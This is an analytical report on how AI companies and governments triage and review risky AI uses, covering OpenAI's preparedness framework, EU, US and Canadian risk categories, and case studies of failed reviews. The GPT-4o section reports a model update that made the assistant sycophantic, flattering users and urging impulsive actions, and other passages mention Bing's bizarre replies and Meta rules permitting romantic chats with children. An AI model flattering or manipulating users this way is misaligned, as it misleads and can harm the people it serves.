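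In August 2026, OpenAI warned that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the next threshold, Critical, in cybersecurity. The 2025 framework would then require OpenAI to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and feedback, and began rewriting the framework. OpenAI said that it had written much of the original framework in December 2023 and that the framework no longer suited models able to hack autonomously.

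The risk in rewriting thresholds is that a company may do so because its newest product is about to cross one, rather than because it has learned more about the danger. These motives are easier to tell apart if the company applies the old and new rules to the same past models and publishes where the results differ.

### Gates before release

A company that reviews a model only at public release would miss risks that arise while its own staff use it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides the process into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains that a model must pass a safety review, covering both the model and its safeguards, before it moves to the next stage.

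Before employees can use a model in their ordinary work, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether people can oversee it effectively. Before public release, the company runs further safety evaluations and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers. The board's safety committee oversees the process, and the Safety Advisory Group may examine decisions at any stage. Because the group's review is discretionary, the escalation threshold still affects which decisions it sees.

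OpenAI also wants a check during the research stage. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (OpenAI, September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument about risk supported by evidence, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and is still working on the framework.

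CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". This shows that OpenAI is willing to withhold a finished model, but one case can't show how often it should have done so, or whether the advisory group and the chief executive initially agreed.

### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

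The advisory group depends on other staff for its evidence, which is why reports about OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm, attracted attention in August 2026. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) covered the claim that a restructuring had eliminated the team. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in July, but the company disputed this and said the team remained.

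The restructuring's effect on review capacity is unknown. Moving specialists into product teams could give them earlier access to new models, but it could also make them report to managers who want to launch. The formal process would look the same either way, because the Safety Advisory Group would still receive a report on each covered model. The 2025 framework makes OpenAI's leadership responsible for providing enough resources but sets no minimum number of staff or hours for an assessment. Comparing actual staff numbers and assessment hours before and after the restructuring would help show whether capacity changed.

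### What the companies publish

The table lists the figures from these documents and news reports. For Microsoft, it covers the account of release reviews. A dash means these sources give no figure.

| | Microsoft | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Volume** | Nearly 2,500 generative AI cases and more than 450 Sensitive Use cases in a year, with possible overlap | Tens of thousands of risk reviews a year | — |
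| **Share escalated** | About 15% to 18% had a Sensitive Use review; share reaching senior executives not given | 2025 plan: at least 10% to human reviewers | Rule: all covered models go to the Safety Advisory Group |
| **Share changed or stopped** | — | — | No share, but one withheld model reported |
| **Waiting time** | — | "Instant" for most automated decisions; no figure for human reviews | — |
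| **Review staff** | — | — | — |
| **Missed cases** | — | — | — |

The rows for review staff and missed cases are empty, and no company reports what share of its reviews changed or stopped a launch. By contrast, Elion's small survey of US health systems covered both staffing and the number of decisions per month, which was enough to show a growing backlog.

OpenAI has committed to publishing more about individual decisions than about totals. In its 2025 framework, the company promises that for major deployments it will publish the scope of testing, the results for each tracked capability and the reasons for its decision, although it may redact sensitive details. Outside experts can examine those reasons, whereas a count of 2,500 reviews doesn't include any. Even a full set of these reports would leave out most of the models that OpenAI decided not to release.

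It is hard to judge the quality of triage from a count of reviews without outcomes. The invented company could report sending 345 of its 2,000 use cases to the board whether triage had caught most of the high-risk cases or missed most of them. A rise from 345 to 450 the next year could mean the company had become more careful, its products had become riskier or its forms had started flagging trivial features.

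Companies could fill some of the gaps without revealing anything about their products. For example, if they reported the average number of open cases as well as the number arriving each week, readers could calculate the average review time. In a stable system, the average number of open cases equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each case stays open. Microsoft receives about nine Sensitive Use cases a week. If it typically had 36 open, the average review would take four weeks, and if it had 108 open, it would take twelve. The review time would be more useful if the company also reported how many cases led to a change in the launch plan.

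## Government rules that sort AI uses by risk

Microsoft wrote its own criteria for its reviewers, although some of the criteria resemble legal categories. Governments must write criteria that thousands of organisations can apply to very different systems. The European Union lists specific purposes and allows exemptions. US federal agencies apply a general definition case by case, while Canadian federal departments fill in a questionnaire that produces a score.

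The resulting labels don't usually send a system to a senior board. In EU law, "high-risk" uses carry extra requirements, and a system can launch once it meets them. The label therefore covers far more cases than "high-risk" did in the earlier examples, where it meant only those that a competent review would change or stop.

A hypothetical tool makes the rules easier to compare. A public agency receives 10,000 sickness benefit claims a month. Software uses each applicant's income, address and past claims to estimate the probability of fraud, and staff investigate the 500 highest-ranked claims before paying them. A person makes every final decision. If 100 claims are fraudulent and the software places 60 of them in the top 500, the other 440 applicants under investigation are honest and wait longer for their money.

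### The EU's list of uses

The EU's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk in two cases. The first is when the system is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside conformity check, or is such a product itself. The second is when its use falls under Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and essential services. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online overview of the law, gives software that scores exams or sorts CVs as examples.

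The list is exhaustive, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026). A dangerous use that is not on the list is therefore not high-risk by this route until the Commission adds it.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Annex III rules by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the product rules to 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. According to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

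Official guidance on classification was late too. The Commission was expected to publish it by 2 February 2026 but released a draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 June. It set no formal timetable for adopting a final version, according to *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

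Under the draft, adding a human check does not take a system off the list, because the check does not change the system's purpose. At Advocate Health, by contrast, a nurse who checks every ranking changes the answer to one of the screening questions. The Commission's approach prevents a team from avoiding the rules by adding a person who approves whatever the software recommends.

### Four exemptions and one exception to them

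Article 6(3) lets a provider, usually the organisation that developed the system, exempt a listed use from high-risk status if the system does at least one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of a human activity that is already complete
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
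- performs a preparatory task for an assessment

The provider does not have to show separately that the risk is low. The European Commission says that such systems typically do not materially influence a decision, and that providers should interpret the conditions narrowly.

Small differences in a system's task can change its classification. Software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for performs a narrow procedural task, but software that ranks the applications does not. A chatbot that tells a benefits officer an applicant's age can be exempt, but it is high-risk if it answers legal questions about whether the applicant qualifies.

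Some exemptions depend heavily on what people do with the output. The draft exempts a tool that summarises medical reports for a benefits officer, provided the officer reviews the relevant information before deciding. But a summary that omits a diagnosis could affect the decision as much as a bad ranking. If officers were as hurried as the Singapore physicians who dismissed most alerts in under three seconds, the exemption would depend on a review that rarely happened.

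No exemption is available to a system that profiles people. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate characteristics such as health, finances, reliability or behaviour. The fraud tool does this, so the agency could not exempt it even if ranking counted as a preparatory task. The draft also gives an almost identical example: software that flags sickness benefit applications for a human case handler to investigate. The Commission classifies this software as high-risk because a flag can lead to scrutiny, delay or refusal.

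The agency would then have to assess the tool's effects on fundamental rights before using it and send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is taking comments until 15 January 2027 on a draft template for these assessments.

### The US definition of high-impact AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for US federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. The memorandum defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. As in the EU, human oversight alone does not remove a system from the category.

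OMB also listed purposes that agencies should presume to be high-impact, including decisions about access to important federal benefits. An agency can rebut the presumption by documenting why a particular use does not meet the definition. Officials have more discretion here than under the EU's four exemptions, because they can consider how much a decision depends on the AI.

For high-impact uses, agencies must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a specific use if following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations.

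The fraud tool would probably be high-impact, but an official could argue otherwise. Staff investigate a claim mainly because of the tool's score, but they refuse it mainly because of what they find. The classification then depends on whether the investigation itself has a significant effect. A three-week delay could leave an applicant unable to pay rent, whereas a check completed the same afternoon might make no difference.

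Agencies' published inventories of AI uses show how unevenly the categories can apply. The first combined inventory for 2024 followed an earlier memorandum that asked agencies to identify uses affecting rights or safety. Agencies placed 227 of just over 1,700 uses, about 13%, in those categories. The Department of Veterans Affairs placed more than half of its own uses there, but it may have more consequential uses because it runs a large hospital system. An auditor would have to compare how agencies classify similar tools to find out whether they apply the definition differently.

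Waiver counts are also ambiguous. An agency with no waivers may meet every requirement, or it may have decided that its most difficult systems aren't high-impact and so don't need waivers.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers software that makes or supports administrative decisions. Before using such software, a federal department must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the result. The version in use in 2025 has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, such as consultation and data checks.

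Each risk answer earns points, and the raw impact score is the total as a percentage of the maximum. The department deducts 15% of the raw score if the mitigation answers earn at least 80% of their own maximum. The final percentage determines the level.

| Level | Score | Expected effect | Main review duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| **I** | 0–25% | Little or none; reversible and brief | No peer review |
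| **II** | 26–50% | Moderate; probably reversible and short-term | Review by at least one qualified expert |
| **III** | 51–75% | High; hard to reverse and ongoing | Expert review, a human final decision and approval by the department's deputy head |
| **IV** | 76–100% | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | Review by at least two experts or publication in a peer-reviewed journal, a human final decision and approval by the Treasury Board |

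Only the top two levels require approval from senior officials, so the score works much like the escalation threshold in a company's triage. The Treasury Board, a committee of government ministers, acts as the equivalent of the senior review board for Level IV.

Suppose the fraud tool has a raw score of 58%, which puts it in Level III. It stays there if its mitigation answers earn 79% of the available points, but at 80% its score falls to 49.3% and it moves to Level II. One extra safeguard could therefore mean that the directive no longer requires a person to make the final decision or the deputy head to give approval.

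The deduction changes a system's level only if the raw score is slightly above a boundary. It can move a system from Level III to Level II if the raw score is between 51% and about 59%, and from Level IV to Level III if it is between 76% and about 88%. A tool that scores 65% stays at Level III with the same safeguards. A deduction that grew with each improvement would give departments less reason to concentrate on reaching the 80% mitigation threshold.

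The total score can also understate one very serious risk unless the department adds a mandatory trigger for the most serious answers. Wells and colleagues rejected composite scores because of this weakness.

### The same tool under three rules

| | EU | US | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main question** | Is the purpose on the list, and does an exemption apply? | Is the output a principal basis for a decision with significant effects? | How many points do the answers earn? |
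| **Who answers first** | The provider | The agency | The department |
| **Effect of a human final decision** | Does not remove high-risk status | Does not by itself remove high-impact status | Can lower the score |
| **Likely result for the fraud tool** | High-risk, with no exemption | Probably high-impact | Level II or III, if the raw score is 58% |

All three systems would require some scrutiny of the fraud tool, even though a person decides each claim. They would probably also treat a tool that only detects missing pages in an application as low risk. The EU draft classes flagging incomplete forms as a narrow procedural task, a US agency could reasonably conclude that the tool has no significant effect, and the Canadian questionnaire would probably give it a low score.

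The rules differ more when the tool handles different claimants or payments. If it ranked companies' claims for reimbursement, it would fall outside the EU's category for public benefits, which covers only natural persons. The category also excludes tax remission, even though a three-week delay might harm a taxpayer waiting for relief as much as someone waiting for sickness benefit. The US and Canadian tests would depend more on how the delay affected the claimant.

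The EU's own list also treats fraud detection differently from one entry to another. The entry on credit scoring exempts systems that detect financial fraud, but the entry on public benefits does not. A company that used a single "fraud detection" trigger would lose this distinction.

### How consistently people apply the categories

In 2023, appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI, classified 106 business AI systems under a draft of the AI Act. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% to be low-risk, and one system appeared to be prohibited. It could not classify the remaining 40%. Depending on how regulators resolved those cases, the high-risk share could have been from 18% to 58%.

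If the invented company's 2,000 use cases followed the same pattern, 360 would clearly be high-risk under the law and another 800 would be unclear. Sending both groups to the board would give it 1,160 cases a year, almost three times its capacity of 400. This is only an illustration, because appliedAI did not choose its sample at random and EU lawmakers later revised the rules. The Commission's examples should settle some of the unclear cases. Reclassifying the same 106 systems under the new guidance would show how many remain.

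In a proper test of consistency, several people would classify the same systems independently. The test should include enough borderline systems to reveal disagreements. If few of the systems are high-risk, the results should include kappa as well as raw agreement, as they did in the Swedish study of drug alerts.

High agreement between two language models on how to classify a use case can also be misleading, because both might rely on the same incomplete description. If the benefits agency wrote that its tool "recommends which team should handle each claim", both might match it to the Commission's example of case-handler allocation, which is outside the high-risk category. The description would be accurate, but it would omit that one team investigates fraud and the other pays claims.

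### When organisations classify themselves

EU providers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies. They must document their reasoning before launch and register the exempt system in a public database. The EU simplified the registration form in 2026 but still requires registration. Authorities can ask for the documented reasoning, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

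Registration lets an auditor sample the exemptions that providers claim. But a provider that decides its system is not on the Annex III list does not have to register that decision. The least visible way to avoid high-risk status is therefore to describe the system's purpose so that it falls outside the list.

To limit this, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains in its guidance on general principles that a provider cannot escape the category merely by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service while its marketing promotes them. Authorities should consider the instructions, sales materials and technical documents together. The draft on Annex III also treats connected components as one system, so a provider can't divide a high-risk tool into several apparently harmless parts. These rules make gaming harder,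 but someone still has to examine the materials and notice that the parts are connected.

A New York City law shows how difficult it can be for outsiders to tell whether a company is legitimately exempt from a rule. Employers must publish bias audits of hiring software that substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Lucas Wright and colleagues examined 391 employers in a study published in 2024 and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to job applicants. Some of the other employers may not have used such software, and others may have decided that it played too small a part in their decisions for the law to apply. Employers did not have to publish that reasoning, so the researchers could not tell legitimate exemptions from evasion.

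Research ethics committees have dealt with a similar conflict of interest. Many low-risk studies in the US, including some surveys, are exempt from full ethics review. In 2015, federal agencies proposed letting researchers fill out an official online questionnaire and rely on the result if their answers were accurate. The agencies left the questionnaire out of the final rule in 2017. The US Office for Human Research Protections has recommended that researchers not decide alone whether their own studies are exempt, because of the potential conflict of interest.

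The Federal Demonstration Partnership, an association of US research institutions and federal agencies, piloted such a questionnaire and compared researchers' answers with decisions by ethics staff. An AI review programme could run a similar pilot for a few months, with product teams classifying their own use cases and independent reviewers classifying the same ones without seeing the teams' answers.

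The direction of the disagreements would be as useful to know as their number. Suppose the two groups disagreed on 20 of 200 use cases. If teams chose the lower risk category in ten and the higher one in ten, unclear wording would probably be the cause. If they chose the lower category in 18, optimism or self-interest would be more likely. The company could address unclear wording with better examples, but it would need independent checks if teams consistently understated the risk.

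### Lists, scores and overload

A list makes the result easier to predict. A team planning the fraud tool can learn from the Commission's example that the tool will be high-risk before it writes any code. With Canada's questionnaire, the team may not know its level until it has answered dozens of questions, and a later design change can alter the score. But a team that wants to avoid review can also use the list to see which descriptions to avoid. Teams can game a questionnaire too, by revising a few answers until a score near a boundary falls below it. Keeping every version of the form would let reviewers see these changes and ask whether the system changed too.

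Lists can also cover too many harmless systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the EU demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the recent amendments "more cosmetic than real". The criticism is persuasive where the amendments delay requirements, since postponing a requirement does not reduce the number of systems it covers.

However, the European Union's amendments narrowed one category. AI that only assists users, adds convenience or improves performance, without affecting safety, no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. For example, software that adjusts a machine to save energy would normally fall outside the category, but not if a fault could make the machine injure its operator.

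A company could narrow its own mandatory triggers in the same way. If a "uses health data" trigger sends every appointment reminder tool to the board for review, the company could exempt those tools unless an error could delay urgent care.

Companies should be especially careful about copying a legal category as a trigger for board review. Lawmakers can apply a broad category to thousands of providers because each provider does most of the work, but a company's board has to read every case its trigger escalates. The fraud tool's legal status is a good reason for specialists to examine it. Whether the board should also see it depends on what the specialists find, such as how many honest claimants the tool delays and whether those people can quickly challenge the decision.

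## AI releases that avoided or passed review and then caused trouble

Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta each ran into public trouble over an AI product or policy, even though all three had staff who reviewed such things. A harmful use case can get through review in several ways. A team may never submit it, it may be triaged as not needing senior review, decision-makers may not treat a warning as a reason to stop, or reviewers may examine it and approve it. Lowering the escalation threshold directly addresses only the cases that triage kept from senior reviewers.

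| Point of failure | Case | Would a lower threshold have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| **Never submitted** | Reported test of GPT-4 in India, 2022 | No |
| **Submitted but below the threshold** | Microsoft's services to an Israeli military unit, withdrawn in 2025 (the closest fit) | Only if reviewers could have learned the purpose |
| **Warning not counted as a reason to stop** | OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Probably not |
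| **Reviewed and approved** | Meta's chatbot rules, exposed in August 2025 | No |

### A test that reportedly skipped the safety board

In 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a review process under a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft said in 2023 that the two companies had defined capability thresholds that trigger a review before a model's first release or "downstream deployment", and that they had used the process on GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model.

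Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told the New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained an unreleased version of GPT-4. According to the report, which the NZ Herald reprinted, Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft did not have the safety board's approval. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch.

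Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw denied this at the time, saying that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models and that a predecessor of the safety board had approved the first release based on GPT-4, in early 2023. Microsoft had previously told Semafor that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, based on "earlier models".

Later accounts support Kokotajlo. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises a book excerpt by the journalist Keach Hagey, in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, fails to tell the company's directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without approval. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, testified in May 2026 that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India before the safety board evaluated it. Sworn testimony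 carries more weight than Kokotajlo's second-hand report, though the board's records would be better evidence than either. Even if GPT-4 was reviewed before its 2023 launch, the 2022 test could still have gone unreviewed.

Campbell also said that the model posed no huge risk and that her concern was the precedent. Reviewers might therefore have approved the test after a full review, in which case it was not high-risk. But a review could still have been useful. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India seem to have encountered the chatbot and its rude replies months before it told a New York Times columnist that it was in love with him.

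A lower capability threshold would not have changed the outcome, because GPT-4 was already powerful enough to need a review. A technical control, such as a release system that blocks all outside users from a model until the board records its approval, might have changed it. The rule should also define a limited test as a release, since a team could in good faith take "first release" to mean the public launch.

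The directors also had trouble finding out what the safety board had decided. In Hagey's account, Altman told them that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but one director, Helen Toner, later learned that it had approved only one. The safety board could have prevented this confusion by sending its decisions to the directors itself.

### An ordinary contract with a military customer

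On 6 August 2025, the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft announced a review on 15 August. On 25 September, Microsoft's president told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. Smith said investigators had used only the company's own business records and had not opened the customer's files. He acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft's privacy commitments prevented it from seeing.

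Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, doesn't say whether senior reviewers ever considered the contract. It describes a standard commercial relationship with Israel's defence ministry. After the attacks of 7 October 2023, Microsoft also gave the Israeli government emergency help beyond its standard terms, approving some requests and refusing others. It seems to have scrutinised these unusual requests closely, while the surveillance project ran under an ordinary contract. "Below the threshold" is therefore the closest fit, though this is an inference.

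A mandatory trigger for national security customers would have sent the contract to senior reviewers, but they would still have needed to know what the unit planned to store. According to The Decoder, Microsoft says nobody told its chief executive. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) describes concern among senior managers that some employees in Israel had not been fully open with headquarters about what they knew. Several employees who managed projects with the unit had served in it or were reservists. If the file had described the project only as cloud storage for a defence ministry, the reviewers would have had little reason to refuse it.

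Microsoft is changing its checks before national security contracts and re-examining what triggers extra due diligence. It also plans periodic reviews when a project or the political situation changes. These matter because a customer can find a new use for a service years after signing. Employees can report concerns anonymously through a new section of an internal portal. The company is also reviewing how it oversees security clearances in some countries, since employees with clearances may not be allowed to tell headquarters what a project involves.

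The amount of data a customer stores could also trigger a review. Leaked documents reportedly mentioned 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data on servers in the Netherlands, though it is unclear how much of it belonged to this unit. Rapid growth in storage could prompt Microsoft to ask what the files contained, which the growth alone would not reveal.

Withdrawing a service later is a poor substitute for checking its use early. An Israeli security official told the Associated Press that Microsoft's decision to withdraw service would not damage the military's operational capabilities, according to SecurityWeek. Microsoft would not say how it would stop the military from moving the surveillance to one of its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. Reports at the time also suggested that the ministry planned to transfer the data to a competitor.

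### Good test results and uneasy testers

Reviewers may hear a warning and still not act on it. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses* describes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about "inaccurate or bizarre" responses from Bing's chatbot, which Microsoft still launched in February 2023.

Two years later, on 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, despite its own testers' unease. The update made the model sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

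OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a candid account of the review. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including one that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Tests on prepared questions generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI decided that the users' response outweighed the testers' doubts.

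The favourable results deserved less weight. None of OpenAI's deployment tests specifically tracked sycophancy, so good scores were little evidence that the model was free of it. The user trial could even have been misleading, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers and might have rated a sycophantic model above a balanced one. The testers' unease was weak evidence, but it was the most relevant to the problem.

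Weak evidence can justify a delay. Suppose one update in ten has a serious behavioural fault, and testers feel uneasy about 70% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. Their unease then raises the probability of a fault from 10% to 28%. OpenAI should hold the update for more testing if releasing a faulty one is more than about 2.6 times as bad as delaying a sound one.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. It then started adding sycophancy tests to its deployment process. It also committed to blocking launches over issues such as deception or personality, even if it could not measure them perfectly and user trials looked good.

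Treating such problems as reasons to stop the launch would probably have helped more than a lower escalation threshold, because the people who approved it already knew about the testers' doubts. A more senior group with the same evidence could easily have made the same choice. A threshold based on the size of a change might also have failed, since OpenAI expected this update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance.

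### Rules that staff had approved

Meta's reviewers approved rules that the company later disowned. On 14 August 2025, Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025) revealed an internal document on chatbot behaviour that allowed Meta's bots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". According to the document, which ran to more than 200 pages, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved it. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* carries the Reuters report in full.

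Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and said it had removed the passages on flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages erroneous and contrary to Meta's policies, which he admitted the company had enforced inconsistently. Meta did not change other passages that Reuters had questioned, and it declined to share the updated document. In a letter, Senator Markey's office criticised the company for using the guidelines internally and revising them only when the press exposed them.

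A lower threshold can't help once reviewers have approved something. The remedy depends on how the passages got through, which Stone did not explain in the statement. If the approvers read and accepted them, Meta needed reviewers with more expertise in child safety and the power to refuse. If they skimmed a very long document, Meta needed a separate approval for each section on children. If somebody added the passages afterwards, Meta needed to send changes back for review. The document also restricted how chatbots could describe children under 13, so a drafting mistake seems unlikely.

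An error in the rules can do more damage than a wrong decision about one product. Staff and contractors used these rules to decide what the chatbots should learn to do. A contractor troubled by a romantic reply to a child could have checked the rules and found that they allowed it, and more checks against the same rules would have given the same result.

### When a lower threshold lets more through

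We can compare these failures using the company with 2,000 use cases a year. Suppose its teams submit 40 high-risk cases but launch another ten without submitting them, and executives overrule the board on 10% of the high-risk cases it tries to stop. With the recognition rates assumed earlier, the following numbers of high-risk cases would launch each year.

| How the high-risk case gets through | Cut-off 1.0 | Cut-off 0.5 |
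|---|---|---|
| **Never submitted** | 10 | 10 |
| **Not escalated** | 6 | 3 |
| **Reviewed and approved** | 5 | 13 |
| **Stopped by the board, then overruled** | 3 | 2 |
| **Total** | 24 | 28 |

The lower cut-off halves the number of cases that triage misses, but the overloaded board approves eight more, so the total rises. Even if the board recognised 85% of high-risk cases at both cut-offs, the lower one would reduce the total only from 24 to about 22. If the company kept the cut-off at 1.0 and got its teams to submit everything, the total would fall to about 18, as long as the extra submissions did not overload the board. After a harmful launch, a company should therefore find out whether the case was never submitted, missed by triage or approved by the board before it changes the threshold.

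### What four public cases leave out

The public learned about these cases through visible failures, leaks, former employees and journalists, but successful reviews usually stay private. Microsoft alone does more than 2,000 reviews a year, so four cases across three companies can't show how often review fails.

The mix of failures is probably unrepresentative too. When executives overrule a warning, there are emails about it and disappointed colleagues, some of whom may later talk to a reporter or testify in court. A junior reviewer who passes a form in five minutes leaves much less to leak, so the lack of a clear example from below the threshold is weak evidence that such failures are rare.

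Warnings also look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. After Bing's launch, Semafor's reporter was bewildered that Microsoft had missed some of the chatbot's more obvious flaws, but excused executives for not reading a few forum posts. A week after the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that its testers had been "hinting at something important", but before the launch it had only the testers' feeling that the model was slightly off.

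How much weight OpenAI should have given the testers' unease depends on how often they felt it. By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. If testers had felt uneasy about all five and only one had gone badly wrong, their warnings would have been right one time in five. If they had felt uneasy only about the April update, OpenAI would have had much less excuse for launching it. To distinguish these cases, a company has to record testers' doubts before every launch, including the launches that go well.

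## How to estimate the high-risk cases that triage misses

A company has to search among the cases its board never saw for dangerous proposals that triage let through, because it can't rely on leaks and lawsuits to reveal them. In the example with 2,000 use cases, 1,655 fall below a cut-off of 1.0, and about six of those are high-risk.

### Why sensitivity looks too high

Verification bias distorts estimates of a test's accuracy when people check positive results more often than negative ones. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example of 500 patients scanned for cancer. The scan looks abnormal in 100 patients, and 75 of them have a biopsy, which finds 50 cancers. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and five of those have cancer. Among patients with biopsies,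 the scan catches 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%.

Begg and Greenes developed a correction that assumes the other patients in each group have cancer at the same rate. Two-thirds of the 100 patients with abnormal scans (67 people) would then have cancer, as would one in eight of the 400 with normal scans (50 people). The scan's sensitivity is therefore 67 out of 117, or 57%.

A review board that sees only escalated cases has even less information about what triage misses. Suppose the board correctly identifies all 34 high-risk cases it receives, and a complaint reveals one of the six that triage missed. The company would calculate a sensitivity of 34 out of 35, or 97%, when the true figure is 34 out of 40, or 85%.

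The Begg and Greenes correction works only if the scan result alone determined who had a biopsy. If doctors biopsied the patients with normal scans who looked most unwell, one in eight would be too high a rate for the rest. An AI review programme would make the same mistake if it examined only the unescalated cases that had drawn complaints, so it should choose at least some of the unescalated cases it examines at random.

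When reviewers find few missed cases, one more or one fewer can greatly change even a valid correction. In Cronin and Vickers's example, the corrected sensitivity would have been 77% if the 40 biopsies had found two cancers, 87% if they had found one and 100% if they had found none. Cronin and Vickers also describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, which one missed case would have reduced to 70%.

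Researchers can reduce the bias by checking nearly everyone. In *Operating characteristics of prostate-specific antigen in men with an initial PSA level*, Ankerst, Chi and colleagues studied PSA, a blood protein that doctors use to screen for prostate cancer. They used a trial that recommended a biopsy to all men who were still free of diagnosed prostate cancer after seven years. About 65% of the men had at least one biopsy. A PSA cut-off of 4.1 caught only 20.5% of the cancers. The figure would probably be higher for men in general, because the trial excluded anyone who started with a PSA above 3.0. Most of the cancers were also lower-grade, so missing one was often less serious than it sounds.

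### Random review below the threshold

The simplest remedy is to fully review a random sample of unescalated cases. If the company reviewed 150 of its 1,655, it would have about a 56% chance of finding none of the six high-risk cases.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a rule for interpreting such a result. If an event has not occurred in n cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. This "rule of three" works because the chance of seeing no events is about e^(−rn), where r is the true rate, and this chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3. For 150 cases the limit is 2%, so triage could have missed as many as 33 high-risk cases among the 1,655. Its sensitivity could then be anywhere from about 51% to 100%.

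Enlarging the sample improves the estimate slowly. To rule out 12 missed cases, the company would need to review about 370 cases and find no high-risk ones. If the pile contained six high-risk cases, the chance of finding none would be only 22%.

Lawyers use the same kind of sample to check searches for evidence. They estimate the elusion rate, which is the share of unread documents that are relevant. In a lawsuit over hip implants, the manufacturer Biomet used keywords to narrow 19.5 million documents to 3.9 million, and sampled the rest. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana's *Order Regarding Discovery of ESI*, the sample indicated that between 0.55% and 1.33% of the rejected documents were relevant. The judge concluded that a new search would find a "comparatively modest number" of documents and would not be worth a million dollars or more.

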